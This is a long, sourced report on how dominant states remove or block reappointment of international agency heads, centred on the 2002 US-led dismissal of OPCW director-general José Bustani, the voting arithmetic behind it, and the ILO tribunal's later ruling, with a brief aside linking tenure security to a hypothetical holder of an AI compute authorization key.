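# Removal and blocked reappointment of international agency heads by dominant states

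## How heads of international agencies are appointed and lose office

In most international organizations, the member states choose a chief official, such as the United Nations secretary-general or the director-general of a technical agency, for a fixed number of years. This official works for all the members and sooner or later has to make a decision that a powerful one dislikes. The United States has opposed three such officials with particular force. It vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali at the United Nations in 1996, led the campaign that removed José Bustani from the chemical weapons agency in 2002, and tried unsuccessfully to block a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei at the nuclear agency in 2005.

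Can an official who answers to many states keep office against the will of one powerful state? The answer also matters for a post that may soon exist, the holder of a compute authorization key, which is a cryptographic secret that AI chips need to start or continue running a given workload. A key-holder could refuse a powerful government something it badly wants, but the refusal would achieve little if the government could arrange for a more compliant successor.

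The chief official of an international agency is generally called the executive head. This person leads the secretariat, the permanent staff who carry out inspections, write reports and keep the organization working between meetings of governments. The appointing body is the organ of member states that chooses the executive head and decides whether to grant another term. A fixed term ends on a known date without anyone having to act. *Selection and Conditions of Service of Executive Heads* (Zahran, Fall and Roman-Morey, 2009), a review for the UN system's Joint Inspection Unit, found that terms across the system ran from three to five years, mostly four or five, and that most organizations limited heads to two consecutive terms.

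### Three routes to office

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has an Executive Council of 41 states and a Conference in which every member state has one vote. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference appoints the director-general on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once. The Conference is supposed to decide matters of substance by consensus. If it can't, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours and tries again to reach consensus. If that fails, the members vote, and the decision needs a two-thirds majority. No state has a veto. A state that is two full years behind on its dues can't vote unless the Conference excuses it.

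Under the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Board of Governors appoints the director general for four years with the approval of the General Conference, where all members sit. The Statute sets no limit on the number of terms. The outgoing Board designates at least ten seats for the states most advanced in atomic technology, and the General Conference elects 22 more. A leading nuclear state can therefore count on a seat, though its vote has the same weight as any other member's. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* require two thirds of those present and voting to appoint a director general. In practice, the final step hides any division in the vote. According to InDepthNews, once a candidate has the support of two thirds of the Board members voting, the Board moves into open session and appoints by acclamation, unless it wants a further secret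 ballot.

Any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto the appointment of a secretary-general. Donaldson (2023), in *The appointment of the UN Secretary-General and other executive heads*, a report for the British charity UNA-UK, quotes the UN Charter's only sentence on the procedure, in Article 97, under which the General Assembly appoints the secretary-general "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". A recommendation needs votes from nine of the Council's fifteen members, with none of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) against. Zahran and colleagues call the selection process unique among the UN system's organizations because of this veto. They also reprint the January 1946 resolution that filled in the details. It set a first term of five years, renewable for another five, and called it desirable for the Council to send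 the Assembly a single name. It also applied the same rules to renewals as to first appointments, so a permanent member can veto an incumbent's reappointment.

Reformers have since made the early stages more open. Candidates now publish a vision statement, disclose who funds their campaign, and take part in webcast dialogues, according to the United Nations' *Selection and Appointment of the Next Secretary-General*. These changes do not affect the Council's vote. Many states want the Assembly to receive more than one name so that it has a choice, but Donaldson found that all five permanent members opposed this, and diplomats described efforts by the five to keep the idea from being debated.

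### Counting two thirds

Whether an agency head keeps the job can depend on how a two-thirds majority is counted. Some rules require two thirds of all members. The OPCW's Executive Council uses this rule, so a proposal there needs the votes of 28 of its 41 members, and an abstention or absence has the same effect as a vote against. Other rules require two thirds of members present and voting, which excludes absent members and, as the IAEA Board's rules specify, those who abstain. A proposal then needs at least two votes in favour for every vote against.

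If 60 states in an organization of 150 vote for a proposal, 30 vote against and 60 abstain or stay away, the proposal fails under the first rule, 40 votes short of the 100 it needs. Under the second rule it passes with the support of two fifths of the membership. A government can therefore get a proposal through under the second rule by persuading enough opponents to abstain. For a state that depends on that government for aid or trade, abstaining is a much smaller favour than voting for the proposal.

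| Body | What an appointment needs | What is enough to stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPCW Executive Council | 28 of 41 members | 14 members who vote no, abstain or stay away |
| OPCW Conference | Two thirds of votes cast | Just over a third of votes cast |
| IAEA Board of Governors | Two thirds of votes cast | Just over a third of votes cast |
| IAEA General Conference | A majority of votes cast | Half of votes cast |
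| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 members, no permanent member against | One permanent member, or any 7 members who withhold support |
| UN General Assembly | Normally a majority of votes cast | Half of votes cast |

Outside the Security Council, a powerful state needs the support of other states. How many it needs depends on whether it is trying to pass a proposal or block one.

### The independence rule

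Formally, governments may not pressure these officials. Under Article 100 of the UN Charter, the secretary-general and the staff may not seek or take instructions from any government, and member states undertake not to try to influence them in their work. The Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same two duties in paragraphs 46 and 47 of Article VIII, as does the IAEA's Statute in Article VII.

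The rule of independence bound international officials before it bound governments. Tavadian (2024), in *The international civil service*, a doctoral thesis at Leiden, traces the idea back to the secretariats of the 1870s and finds that even the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor between the wars, put the duty of loyalty only in its staff regulations and placed no matching obligation on its members. Tavadian defends the rule by arguing that states set up a common secretariat because they do not trust one another, and that it is useful to them only while none of them controls it. An official should therefore have "nothing to lose by doing what is right". On this view, a state that pressures an executive head wrongs all the other members, who agreed to the arrangement on the understanding that no state would do so.

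The executive head is independent of each government but answerable to all of them together. The OPCW's director-general is responsible to the Conference and the Council, and the IAEA's is "subject to the control of the Board of Governors". These bodies consist of the same governments that may not give the head instructions. A state that demands a different inspection report from the director-general has plainly broken the rule. If it instead waits, declares that it has lost confidence in the director-general's management, and asks the other members to vote, it may be punishing the report, or it may be doing its job as a member of an appointing body. Article VIII contains no test for telling these apart, and paragraph 47 sets no penalty of its own. Zahran and colleagues fairly describe re-election as an implicit performance evaluation, but a grievance can easily be presented as one.

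### Four ways to lose the post

Removal means ending an appointment before its fixed term ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no clause allowing removal for any reason. Zahran and colleagues think the bodies that appoint can also end a mandate, and they report that most organizations in the UN system provide for this in cases of serious misconduct. They also found that the conditions of termination were often improvised and their legal basis unclear. Staff regulations, which define misconduct and set out procedures for ordinary employees, apply only partly to some executive heads and not at all to others, including the UN secretary-general. Without an agreed procedure for establishing misconduct, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a head was dismissed for cause or for displeasing someone.

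Non-renewal means letting a term run out and refusing a further one that the rules allow. It requires no accusation and can take fewer votes than dismissal. If the OPCW's members treat a dismissal as an ordinary decision of substance, the director-general's opponents need two-thirds of the votes cast. At the end of the first term, the director-general's supporters need the two-thirds majority instead, and opponents can block reappointment with a little over a third of the votes in the Conference, or with 14 Council members who are unwilling to support it. A state could therefore fail to dismiss a director-general but block reappointment with the same allies. At the United Nations, a permanent member of the Security Council can block a secretary-general's reappointment alone.

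Counts of formal dismissals miss officials who resign under pressure, such as Trygve Lie of Norway, the first UN secretary-general. As his five-year term ended, the Security Council could not agree on what should follow, so the General Assembly extended his time by three years without a Council recommendation, with 46 votes in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions. The extension bypassed the Council only formally. According to Donaldson, Lie had lost the support of the permanent members, and he resigned in November 1952, more than fourteen months early. The five permanent members then took until April 1953 to settle on Dag Hammarskjöld. In the meantime Lie, under pressure from Washington, let the FBI into the UN building to investigate the American staff. An official can therefore keep the title for a while after losing most of the support and independence that should come with it.

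A post can also fall empty because nobody can agree on a successor, which could happen at the United Nations. António Guterres leaves on 31 December 2026 after nearly ten years, and on 4 December the Associated Press reported in *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) that the Security Council still had no candidate to recommend. The Council tests opinion in straw polls, secret ballots in which members mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". In mid-October it used red ballots for the permanent members for the first time in this contest. Diplomats said that each of the three leading candidates had drawn two red "discourage" votes, according to Lederer's *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support* (2026). The front-runner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, had nine "encourage" votes, which would have been enough if no permanent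 member had objected. By 20 November the field had grown to eight, all facing potential vetoes, according to Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026).

The UN Charter has no rule for what happens if a secretary-general's term ends without an agreed successor, as Massoud (2026) points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*. The deputy secretary-general is the obvious stopgap, but Donaldson, who examined the case of a secretary-general who dies or falls ill, concluded that the deputy could stand in only until the secretary-general's own term expired. That would not help here, because the vacancy would begin when Guterres's term expires. The deadlock is not a punishment of Guterres, who has had both terms. The Lowy Institute's *Asking “who will be the next UN Secretary-General” is the wrong question* attributes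 it to what the five powers want the job to be. A state that dislikes the office more than any particular occupant may accept a vacancy.

### Tenure security and legal protection

Tenure security is the degree to which office-holders can expect to keep their office after making decisions that displease those with power over it. It depends on who votes, how votes are counted and how much time is left in the term, so it can change even when the rules stay the same. A UN secretary-general has a good deal of tenure security one year into a first term, but almost none four years in if a permanent member of the Security Council is annoyed.

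Legal protection, by contrast, lets the office-holder bring a claim if the organization breaks the terms of the appointment. The claim usually goes to an administrative tribunal, a court that hears employment disputes between international organizations and their officials. An official with a strong claim may still have no way to stay in office. After the OPCW's Conference ended its director-general's mandate early, a tribunal awarded damages. Zahran and colleagues cite that judgment in recommending that every organization include a possible termination allowance in the executive head's terms of appointment, as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank already do. An allowance is fair to the person who leaves, but it does little to deter the government that wanted the departure. The OPCW had to pay the damages, and its members share its costs on a scale based on the UN's, so states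 that opposed an unlawful dismissal help pay for it, along with those that voted for it.

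## Dismissal during a term: José Bustani, 2002

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in 1997 and had to build the agency from nothing. Its membership grew from 87 states to 145 in under five years. On 19 May 2000, a year before his first term ran out, the Conference reappointed him for four years, according to the later court judgment extracted in Migalhas' *Afastamento ilegal*. The Conference acted by acclamation, and Bustani wrote that the early renewal had been Washington's idea. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told him in February 2001 that the organization's accomplishments were "very impressive", and in May 2001 the US representative publicly thanked him for his "tireless work". Bustani quoted both compliments to the Americans a year later, in letters that he circulated as the OPCW's *Information Relevant to Item 3 of the Provisional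 Agenda* (2002). His second term should have lasted until 2005 but ended on 22 April 2002.

### The demand that he resign

The United States first tried to get Bustani's own government, Brazil, to withdraw him. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports a US official's account that the campaign began in late January 2002, when the United States, along with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, quietly contacted Brazil. By Bustani's account, Brazil replied that it was satisfied with him and had no say in his future. He objected that the Americans had treated him as an employee of Brazil, although the Convention obliges every member to respect the international character of the post.

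On 18 February a US diplomat told two members of Bustani's office that he had 30 days to leave if he wanted to protect his reputation. Three days later Bustani wrote to Powell, offering to fly to Washington and talk. The US directly requested his resignation on 28 February, and on 1 March he learned that US embassies were asking the governments on the Executive Council to support it.

John Bolton, the under secretary of state whose bureau handled arms control, then went to The Hague to see Bustani. *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, a 2013 New York Times report that ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, gives both men's accounts of the meeting. Bustani remembered an ultimatum with a 24-hour deadline, while Bolton remembered offering "a gracious and dignified exit" if he left voluntarily. The two accounts are compatible, and Bustani had publicly mentioned the offer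 of a dignified departure at the time. He refused on the grounds that all the members had elected him, so he could not slip away at the request of one or a few.

### The charges and his replies

In early March the State Department sent member states a paper listing about thirty complaints. Its spokesman, Richard Boucher, summed them up on 20 March as financial mismanagement, a demoralized staff and "ill-considered initiatives", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

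The OPCW was in financial trouble. In 2001 it carried out only 200 of its 293 planned inspections (Tregonning 2002, *CWC Report*). Donald Mahley, the US representative, conceded that this was not all Bustani's doing, but argued in his speech to the special session that overspending in 2000 and poor management afterwards had made it much worse (Acronym Institute, *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*).

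Bustani blamed the OPCW's financial problems on its members. States that possess chemical weapons have to reimburse the agency for inspecting the weapons' destruction, and the budget counted this money as income before it arrived. In 2000 one state did not destroy what it had planned to, so the reimbursements fell short. In 2001 some members paid so late that the agency could spend only 56 million of the 59.6 million euros due to it, and under its rules the rest would go back to the members as a surplus. He also complained that the United States had imposed the 2001 budget and still owed 1.6 million euros. In response to the charge of mismanagement, he pointed out that the auditors had never reported any and that every chief financial and administrative officer since 1993 had been an American nominated by Washington.

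Other evidence supports parts of both accounts. Figures the British government gave Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Chemical Weapons*, show that Bustani's first drafts asked for budget growth of 12 percent for 2000, 17 percent for 2001 and 24 percent for 2002. The preliminary draft for 2003 asked for 29 percent. Most international organizations had zero budget growth at the time. Members had told him every year to be more realistic, but his requests kept growing. After he left, the US General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, criticized the OPCW's budgeting and management over the whole period since 1997, according to the Acronym Institute's *OPCW Budget Problems Explored in Report to Congress* (2002).

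Yet the shortage of money was real, and it continued after Bustani left. In October 2002 the members raised their contributions for 2003 by 9.9 percent, after three years of no growth, and still left 33 posts vacant. John Gee, the Australian deputy whom Washington accused Bustani of trying to remove, had no obvious reason to defend him. But in August 2002 Gee told Gordon (2002), in *New OPCW Head Appointed*, that late payments by the four states with chemical weapons were a major cause of the shortfall. He also blamed inaccurate budget estimates, though he added that those four states could hardly predict their destruction costs a year ahead.

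Bustani admitted that staff morale was sometimes low, but blamed unstable funding, pressure from some governments to cut jobs, and the lack of a pension fund or a system of promotions. He added that only 6 percent of fixed-term staff had left in 2001, and that their overall turnover was 8 percent, compared with the 15 percent assumed in the budget.

The charge that he kept members uninformed has some support in the OPCW's *Report of the Executive Council on the Performance of Its Activities* (2002). In September 2001 the Council asked him for monthly financial updates and for clarification of figures he had already issued. In December it asked for a fuller explanation of a projected deficit of about 6 million euros for 2002. By March the estimate had fallen to 2.1 million. The Council had also asked the external auditor for a special examination, but decided in June 2001 that it no longer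 needed one. Members were therefore worried about his handling of money well before the American campaign.

The dispute over Gee was more personal. A US official told Brugger that Bustani's attempt to remove his deputy had been the last straw. Bustani denied sidelining Gee and listed the committees that Gee chaired, including those on contracts, investments and the renewal of staff appointments. At the special session, Mahley read from a document that had been given only to the United States, on 5 April. According to the document, Bustani was willing to give Gee's post to an American chosen by Washington if this would make the session unnecessary. If the offer was genuine, it badly damages Bustani's claim that he was defending the independence of his office. The passages that Mahley read refer to Bustani in the third person, so a go-between may have written them, with or without his approval.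 Bustani called the speech slanderous. The next day, in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he said that neither he nor his personal staff had known of any such document.

In its March paper, the State Department accused Bustani of threatening punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him. He answered that he did not choose the sites and that every inspection plan needed four signatures, including his deputy's. He wrote that the United States had received many industrial inspections in 2001 because it had declared its chemical industry three years late. He thought his real offence was treating all members alike. In his speech of 21 April, the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he insisted that inspectors should have the same access everywhere and recalled that one member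 state had tried to make him hand over a copy of every inspection report.

Two outside observers assessed the dispute while the session was meeting. Douglas Scott, who headed a Canadian group on disarmament treaties, reviewed the thirty complaints and found no legal ground for dismissal in any of them, such as corruption, defiance of the members' instructions or abuse of power. He estimated that about a quarter of them stemmed from an inadequate budget, for which he largely blamed the United States. Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification, blamed both sides. He called the American effort "ham fisted" and held Washington partly responsible for the agency's condition because it had not paid its dues. But he also found a good deal wrong with the OPCW's management and openness, and thought that Bustani's "unseemly struggle" to stay had done further harm.

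Findlay's view fits the evidence better than either party's. Bustani budgeted for what he thought the Convention required and expected governments to find the money, which is a serious fault in a manager who depends on them for it. But the members could have dealt with it in milder ways. Brazil proposed a committee to review his conduct and improve relations, but the Council did not adopt the proposal. Bustani also offered to submit to an independent inquiry, which the United States declined to take up.

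### The Council votes no, the Conference votes yes

The Executive Council met from 19 to 22 March. The United States asked Bustani to resign and proposed a motion of no confidence in him. Brazil challenged the Council's authority to consider the motion, but lost. The motion then received 17 votes in favour and 5 against (Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia), with 18 abstentions and one absence. It needed votes from 28 of the Council's 41 members, so it failed by 11. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that the motion had passed, presumably because it had far more votes for than against.

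Accounts also differ on when the Americans introduced the motion. Bustani wrote that they did so on 19 March, while the court judgment gives the date as 21 March. The vote seems to have taken place on Friday 22 March. The Council's report cites a session record of that date, and an Agence France-Presse dispatch in Dawn, *US fails to oust chief of C-arms agency* (2002), also dates the rejection to the Friday.

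Even if the motion had passed, it could not have dismissed him, because the Council has no such power. The same day, the United States asked for a special session of the full Conference, the first in the OPCW's history. Under the rules in the OPCW's *Provisional Agenda of the First Special Session* (2002), a third of the members had to agree within 30 days, which by Bustani's count meant the United States and 48 others. The United States got the support it needed, and the session opened on Sunday 21 April.

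On 2 April Bustani warned the foreign ministers of states outside the Council that abstentions had helped him in the Council but would help the motion pass in the Conference, so any government that wanted him to stay would have to vote no. But a week later his own special assistant told reporters that dismissal would take two thirds of the whole membership, which implied that abstentions would still help him.

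The chairman, Heinrich Reimann of Switzerland, deferred the proposal for the required 24 hours in the hope of a consensus, but Brazil refused. Three ambassadors calculated that ending the appointment early would cost the OPCW €217,335.12. The Conference then voted by roll call. The OPCW's *Report of the First Special Session* (2002) records 48 states in favour, 7 against (Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia) and 43 abstaining. Disarmament Diplomacy at first counted only six against, omitting Belarus. Bustani lost his post immediately. He maintained that the Convention did not allow such a dismissal, a question that later went to a tribunal.

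| | Executive Council, March | Conference, April |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For | 17 | 48 |
| Against | 5 | 7 |
| Abstaining | 18 | 43 |
| Needed under its own rule | 28 of 41 members | 37 of 55 votes cast |
| Result | Failed | Passed |
| Needed under the other body's rule | 15 of 22 votes cast | 97 of 145 members |
| Result under that rule | Would have passed | Would have failed |

The 48 votes for dismissal were 87 percent of those cast but only 33 percent of the membership. If the Conference had required two thirds of the 98 states that took part, including those that abstained, the motion would have needed 66 votes and failed by 18. By Bustani's count, it took 49 states to call the meeting, more than the 37 votes needed to dismiss him there.

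In the April roll call, the 41 Council members divided 18 in favour, 6 against and 16 abstaining, with Cameroon not voting. A month of intense lobbying had added one vote to each side. Some governments may have changed position in ways that cancelled out, but this cannot be checked because accounts of the March vote name only the five opponents. Under the Council's rule, the motion would have failed again. The United States won in April because it took the motion, with much the same level of support, to a body that ignores abstentions. Among the states outside the Council, 30 voted to dismiss Bustani, 27 abstained and only Belarus voted to keep him.

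Bustani would have kept his post if 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted no, because 25 votes against would have defeated a motion with 48 in favour. The abstaining states included France, Argentina, South Africa, Indonesia and Pakistan. They had received his warning about abstentions nearly three weeks earlier, or had sat on the Council in March and seen the other voting rule applied. Most of them probably knew what an abstention would do and preferred it to a quarrel with Washington.

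### Dues and arrears

The United States paid 22 percent of the OPCW's budget. Bustani wrote in his letter of 2 April that it had threatened not to pay unless he left. An OPCW official told Brugger of "implicit threats" to withhold the rest of the year's dues, and diplomats later told the New York Times that Washington had warned that Japan and others would do the same. These accounts all come from Bustani or unnamed officials, and no American document setting out the threat has come to light. But the later American payments are consistent with such a threat. According to Tregonning, the United States paid the last of its 2002 dues on 15 May, just over three weeks after the dismissal, and settled almost half of what it owed for inspections at its weapons sites.

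The American contribution for 2002 was 12 million euros, of which 6 million had already arrived. At the special session, Bustani asked the members whether another 6 million was too much to pay for the agency's independence, or 10 to 12 million if other states also withheld their dues. This was a lot of money for an agency that was already leaving posts empty and cancelling inspections. The other members could have covered it between them, but a government that feared the OPCW's collapse could prevent it more easily by letting Bustani go. Two days after the vote, the British government told Parliament that its overriding concern had been the Convention's long-term viability (Hansard, 2002). The reason it gave was that Bustani had lost the confidence of many Council members. Bustani recalled the British ambassador telling him that London had sent instructions to vote with Washington.

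Several members that had lost their voting rights over arrears reportedly paid up in the last days or even hours before the vote. On the day of the vote, Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had paid the arrears of some of these members in return for their support. An unnamed State Department official replied the next day that there was "absolutely nothing" to the stories and that Washington had not given anyone money for arrears.

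Paying other states' arrears to restore their votes would have been cheap for Washington. The OPCW's *States Parties in Arrears in the Payment of Their Financial Contributions* (2002) lists how much each of the 30 states still without a vote on 22 April needed to pay to regain it. The amount was under 16,000 euros each for 24 of them and about 569,000 euros for all 30 together, a small fraction of one year's American dues. But Nicaragua, which needed only 88 euros, sent a delegation to The Hague and still had no vote. Eleven other states on the list also attended without one. If Washington was buying votes, it passed over some that would have cost very little.

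The payments could not have decided the result either. With seven votes against it, the motion needed only 14 in favour and received 48, so it would have passed even if 34 of its supporters had been absent. The threat to the budget is the much more serious accusation, because it could have influenced the states that abstained, the only ones that could have kept him in office.

### Iraq and other explanations

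Bustani has always believed that the real reason for his dismissal was Iraq. He told the New York Times in 2013 that Iraq and Libya had indicated in late 2001 that they wanted to join the Convention, and that the OPCW had begun planning a visit to Iraq for January 2002. A state that joins has to declare its chemical weapons and let inspectors check. His experts believed that Iraq's chemical weapons had been destroyed in the 1990s. An inspection that found nothing would have undercut the American case for invading, and by his account the plan "caused an uproar in Washington".

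Bolton dismissed this in the same report, wrongly saying that Bustani "made that argument after we invaded". In his letter of 2 April 2002, nearly a year before the invasion began in March 2003, Bustani listed the attempt to bring Iraq into the treaty among the initiatives that Washington held against him, and he repeated the point in his speech to the Conference. Four days before that letter, an unnamed State Department official had told Reuters that it was "silly" of Bustani to claim that the Americans wanted him out of the way of an invasion. According to Brugger, the State Department itself complained in its March paper that Bustani had volunteered his inspectors for work in Iraq over the objections of members and had intruded on a matter for the Security Council.

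The best evidence comes from Avis Bohlen, a career diplomat who had been one of Bolton's deputies. She told the Associated Press, for an investigation that the Sun Journal carried in 2005, that the idea of removing Bustani had not come from Bolton, but that he "leaped on it enthusiastically" and ran the campaign. She said it was the initiative on Iraq "that made Bolton decide he had to go". Bohlen had no evident reason to help Bustani. She and Ralph Earle, a veteran American arms negotiator, both thought he should have consulted Washington before acting, but they also held that recruiting new members, including Iraq, was part of a director-general's job. Reimann, who had chaired the session, told the AP that many had suspected the Americans of not wanting outside meddling over Iraq, and that this "could be the case".

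Bustani also had a grievance against Bolton that predated the plans for Iraq. He wrote in 2002 that Bolton had telephoned him in June 2001 and tried, in a menacing tone, to interfere in decisions that belonged to the director-general. He told Le Monde that Bolton had wanted him to overlook some results of inspections in the United States and to hire particular Americans. Bolton declined to comment for the 2005 investigation, and the call seems to have had no independent witness.

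Iraq probably explains Bolton's determination, but it explains the other 47 votes less well. Germany was among the governments that approached Brazil at the start, and it voted for dismissal, but it refused to join the invasion a year later. Earle remembered real unhappiness in the arms-control bureau over Bustani's management and his habit of acting alone. A British minister told Parliament that a significant number of Council members had said they had lost confidence in him (Hansard, 2002). Such complaints gave governments with no interest in clearing the way for a war a respectable reason to vote with the United States, and the budget gave them a practical reason.

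Bustani has also overstated what his plan could have achieved. He told Saxena in a 2013 interview for The Hindu that there would have been no war if OPCW inspectors had gone to Iraq. United Nations inspectors returned there in November 2002 and found no stockpiles of chemical weapons, but the invasion still went ahead. In the same interview, he complained that even Brazil had not supported him enough, and said India's vote had shocked him because he had counted on India to bring other developing countries along.

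### Finding a successor

Gee, the deputy whose treatment had supposedly been the last straw, ran the agency as acting head for the next three months. The Conference wanted a permanent replacement by 10 June, but at the end of May there were no candidates. Diplomats had expected the next director-general to come from Latin America, as Bustani had, but the Latin American and Caribbean group announced that it would not nominate anyone. The Council opened nominations to all members. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Slovakia each nominated a candidate, then withdrew them when Argentina, which had abstained in April, proposed Rogelio Pfirter, a lawyer and career diplomat. The Conference appointed Pfirter by acclamation on 25 July for a four-year term.

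Washington immediately welcomed the choice of Pfirter, as did Russia, which had voted to keep Bustani. Pfirter promised openness with the member states and prudent management, both of which the Americans had accused Bustani of neglecting. When the New York Times asked him about Iraq, he pointed to the United Nations resolutions already in force, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *New OPCW Director-General* (2002). This was much more cautious than Bustani's approach, though the OPCW did admit Iraq as an observer to its regular Conference that October. On the last afternoon of that meeting, Pfirter told the members that Bustani was contesting his dismissal and wanted compensation.

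## The tribunal ruling on Bustani and what it could restore

On 19 July 2002, six days before the OPCW appointed Rogelio Pfirter to succeed him, Bustani filed a complaint with the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva. He asked the judges to quash his dismissal and award him his pay for the remaining three years and three weeks of his term, but he did not ask for his job back. He also claimed a million euros for his suffering and promised to give the money back to the OPCW for its technical assistance to developing countries. The tribunal ruled in his favour a year later in *Judgment No. 2232* (2003), but awarded him far less than he had claimed for his suffering.

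### A court for international officials

International agencies generally have immunity from national courts, so a dismissed official usually cannot sue in the country where the agency is based. The League of Nations faced this problem in 1925, when an official named Monod appealed to its Council because the secretariat had not taken him back after leave. The Council was a political body and found it hard to judge one person's grievance, so it asked three lawyers to recommend an outcome. Two years later the League's members set up a tribunal for a three-year trial period, and it became permanent in 1931, according to *90 years of contribution of the Administrative Tribunal* (Petrović, 2017). Petrović was the tribunal's registrar at the time of publication.

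The ILO took over the tribunal in 1946, when the League ended, and opened it to other organizations in 1949 at the request of the World Health Organization. By 2017 another 59 organizations had accepted its jurisdiction. The ILO's conference appoints the judges for three-year terms, and they already hold high judicial office in their own countries, often on supreme courts. They apply the official's terms of appointment and the organization's own rules, not any country's labour law, and fill gaps with general principles that legal systems have in common.

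Bustani was able to sue because the OPCW had accepted the Tribunal's jurisdiction in a letter from its director-general dated 2 July 1997, seven weeks after he was appointed to that post. Three judges decided his case on written arguments alone, since neither side had asked for a hearing.

### The OPCW's objections to a hearing

The OPCW argued that the Tribunal could not hear the complaint. The organization had accepted the Tribunal's jurisdiction over disputes with its staff, but it denied that the director-general was a staff member. Its regulations place staff members under the director-general's authority, and its staff rules cover the people whom the director-general appoints, but a director-general can't be his own subordinate or appointee.

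The Tribunal is open to "officials" under its Statute, and the judges found that the head of the secretariat was the OPCW's foremost official. They also found that he was a staff member. The member states had given him benefits under the staff regulations, as they had other senior staff. Paragraph 46 of Article VIII, which forbids taking instructions from governments, also includes him among the staff, since it applies to "the Director-General, the inspectors and the other members of the staff".

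The OPCW also pointed to UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. UNESCO had realized that neither its rules nor its director-general's contract named a court for disputes with him, so in 1999 it added a clause to the contract giving the Tribunal jurisdiction. Bustani's letters of appointment contained no such clause, and the Tribunal had held in an earlier case that parties must agree expressly on a court that would not otherwise have jurisdiction. The judges replied that UNESCO had cleared up a possible doubt for itself, and that organizations without such a clause had not necessarily excluded the Tribunal's jurisdiction.

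The OPCW had a respectable case based on the wording of its staff rules, which were plainly written for people who worked for the director-general. But its reading would have left the director-general, its most exposed official, as the only one without access to a court. The OPCW suggested that Bustani could have tried negotiation, mediation or arbitration instead, although all three would have needed the cooperation of the organization that had just dismissed him.

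The OPCW also objected that staff could appeal only against administrative decisions, whereas the dismissal was a political decision by its highest political body. It cited a case in which the Tribunal had declined to review a resolution of the International Telecommunication Union's governing conference. The judges answered that ending an official's appointment before it expires is an administrative decision, whatever the rank of the body that takes it and "even if it is based on political considerations".

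This test considers what a decision does, not why the members took it. It can be criticized as a shortcut. Governments had fought for months over who should lead the OPCW, and the judges treated the fight as a dispute about an employment contract without admitting how much they had left out. In effect, they put a constitutional limit on the members' power and presented it as employment law. But the alternative would have been worse, because if a political motive were enough to keep courts out, they could not examine the dismissals that most threaten an official's independence.

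The remaining obstacle was procedural, because OPCW staff normally have to go to an internal Appeals Council before the Tribunal. Both sides agreed that this was absurd in Bustani's case. He would have had to ask a body set up under his own authority to examine a decision of the Conference, and his successor would then have made the final ruling. The OPCW concluded that the Tribunal could not receive the complaint, while the judges concluded that he could come straight to them and added that the staff rules allowed it. Their reliance on the rules is the weakest part of the judgment. The rule they cited lets a staff member skip the Appeals Council "in agreement with the Director-General", and nothing in the judgment shows that any director-general had agreed. The judges gave a much better reason when they said that an organization cannot deprive an official of a judge by having an appeals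 procedure that does not fit the case.

### Why the dismissal was unlawful

Bustani had argued that the special session was convened in breach of the rules, and that the Conference had no power to dismiss him, at least without a recommendation from the Executive Council. He also called "lack of confidence" too vague to count as a reason. He claimed that the dismissal breached his contract and that the members had misused their authority by giving in to an American threat to withhold money.

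The OPCW argued that the loss of confidence in Bustani endangered the whole organization and was therefore an exceptional circumstance that justified his dismissal. It denied that the Conference had reheard a matter the Council had already rejected, because the Council had voted on inviting him to resign and the Conference on ending his appointment. It also claimed that members had reappointed him in 2000 only because there was no other candidate. Bustani answered that they had had a year to find one, and that finding his replacement had taken only two months, though it actually took three.

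The judges rejected some of Bustani's arguments, finding that the members had convened the session correctly and that the Conference had broad authority over the secretariat. But they called the reasons for the dismissal "extremely vague". They presumed that the majority agreed with the American charges, which Bustani had answered, but the decision itself made no specific accusation and mentioned only a lack of confidence in him that put the organization in jeopardy.

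The tribunal's central argument, in consideration 16, is that international organizations cannot work properly unless their officials are independent, and that a limited term helps protect an executive head's independence. If the appointing body could end the term whenever it liked, the head would be exposed to outside pressure and political change. That would violate the principles that underlie both paragraphs 46 and 47 of Article VIII and the work of international organizations. The judges concluded that the Conference did not have an "unfettered discretion" to dismiss its director-general.

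The tribunal left open one possible exception, dismissal for grave misconduct. Because such a dismissal would be a punishment, the agency head would need a fair chance to present a defence before an independent and impartial body. Bustani was given no such procedure, so his dismissal breached both his contract and the general principles of international civil service law.

The weakest premise in the judges' argument is that a limited term protects an agency head. A fixed term protects the head from dismissal while it lasts, but when it ends, displeased governments can refuse reappointment. Quayle (2021), in *The Role of International Administrative Law at International Organizations*, notes that officials on short contracts may bow to political influence because they fear non-renewal. Dag Hammarskjöld saw the same danger as UN secretary-general. The judges' argument still holds, because they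 needed to show only that a power to dismiss at will would destroy whatever protection a term does give. Bustani had little to fear from non-renewal, because he was in his second and last permitted term. Anyone who wanted him out before it ended in May 2005 had to dismiss him or make him resign.

The OPCW's defenders could also argue that the Conference's discretion was limited, since a dismissal needed two thirds of the votes cast, which is hard for any one state to secure. But the judges were worried about dismissal without grounds, which a voting threshold does not prevent.

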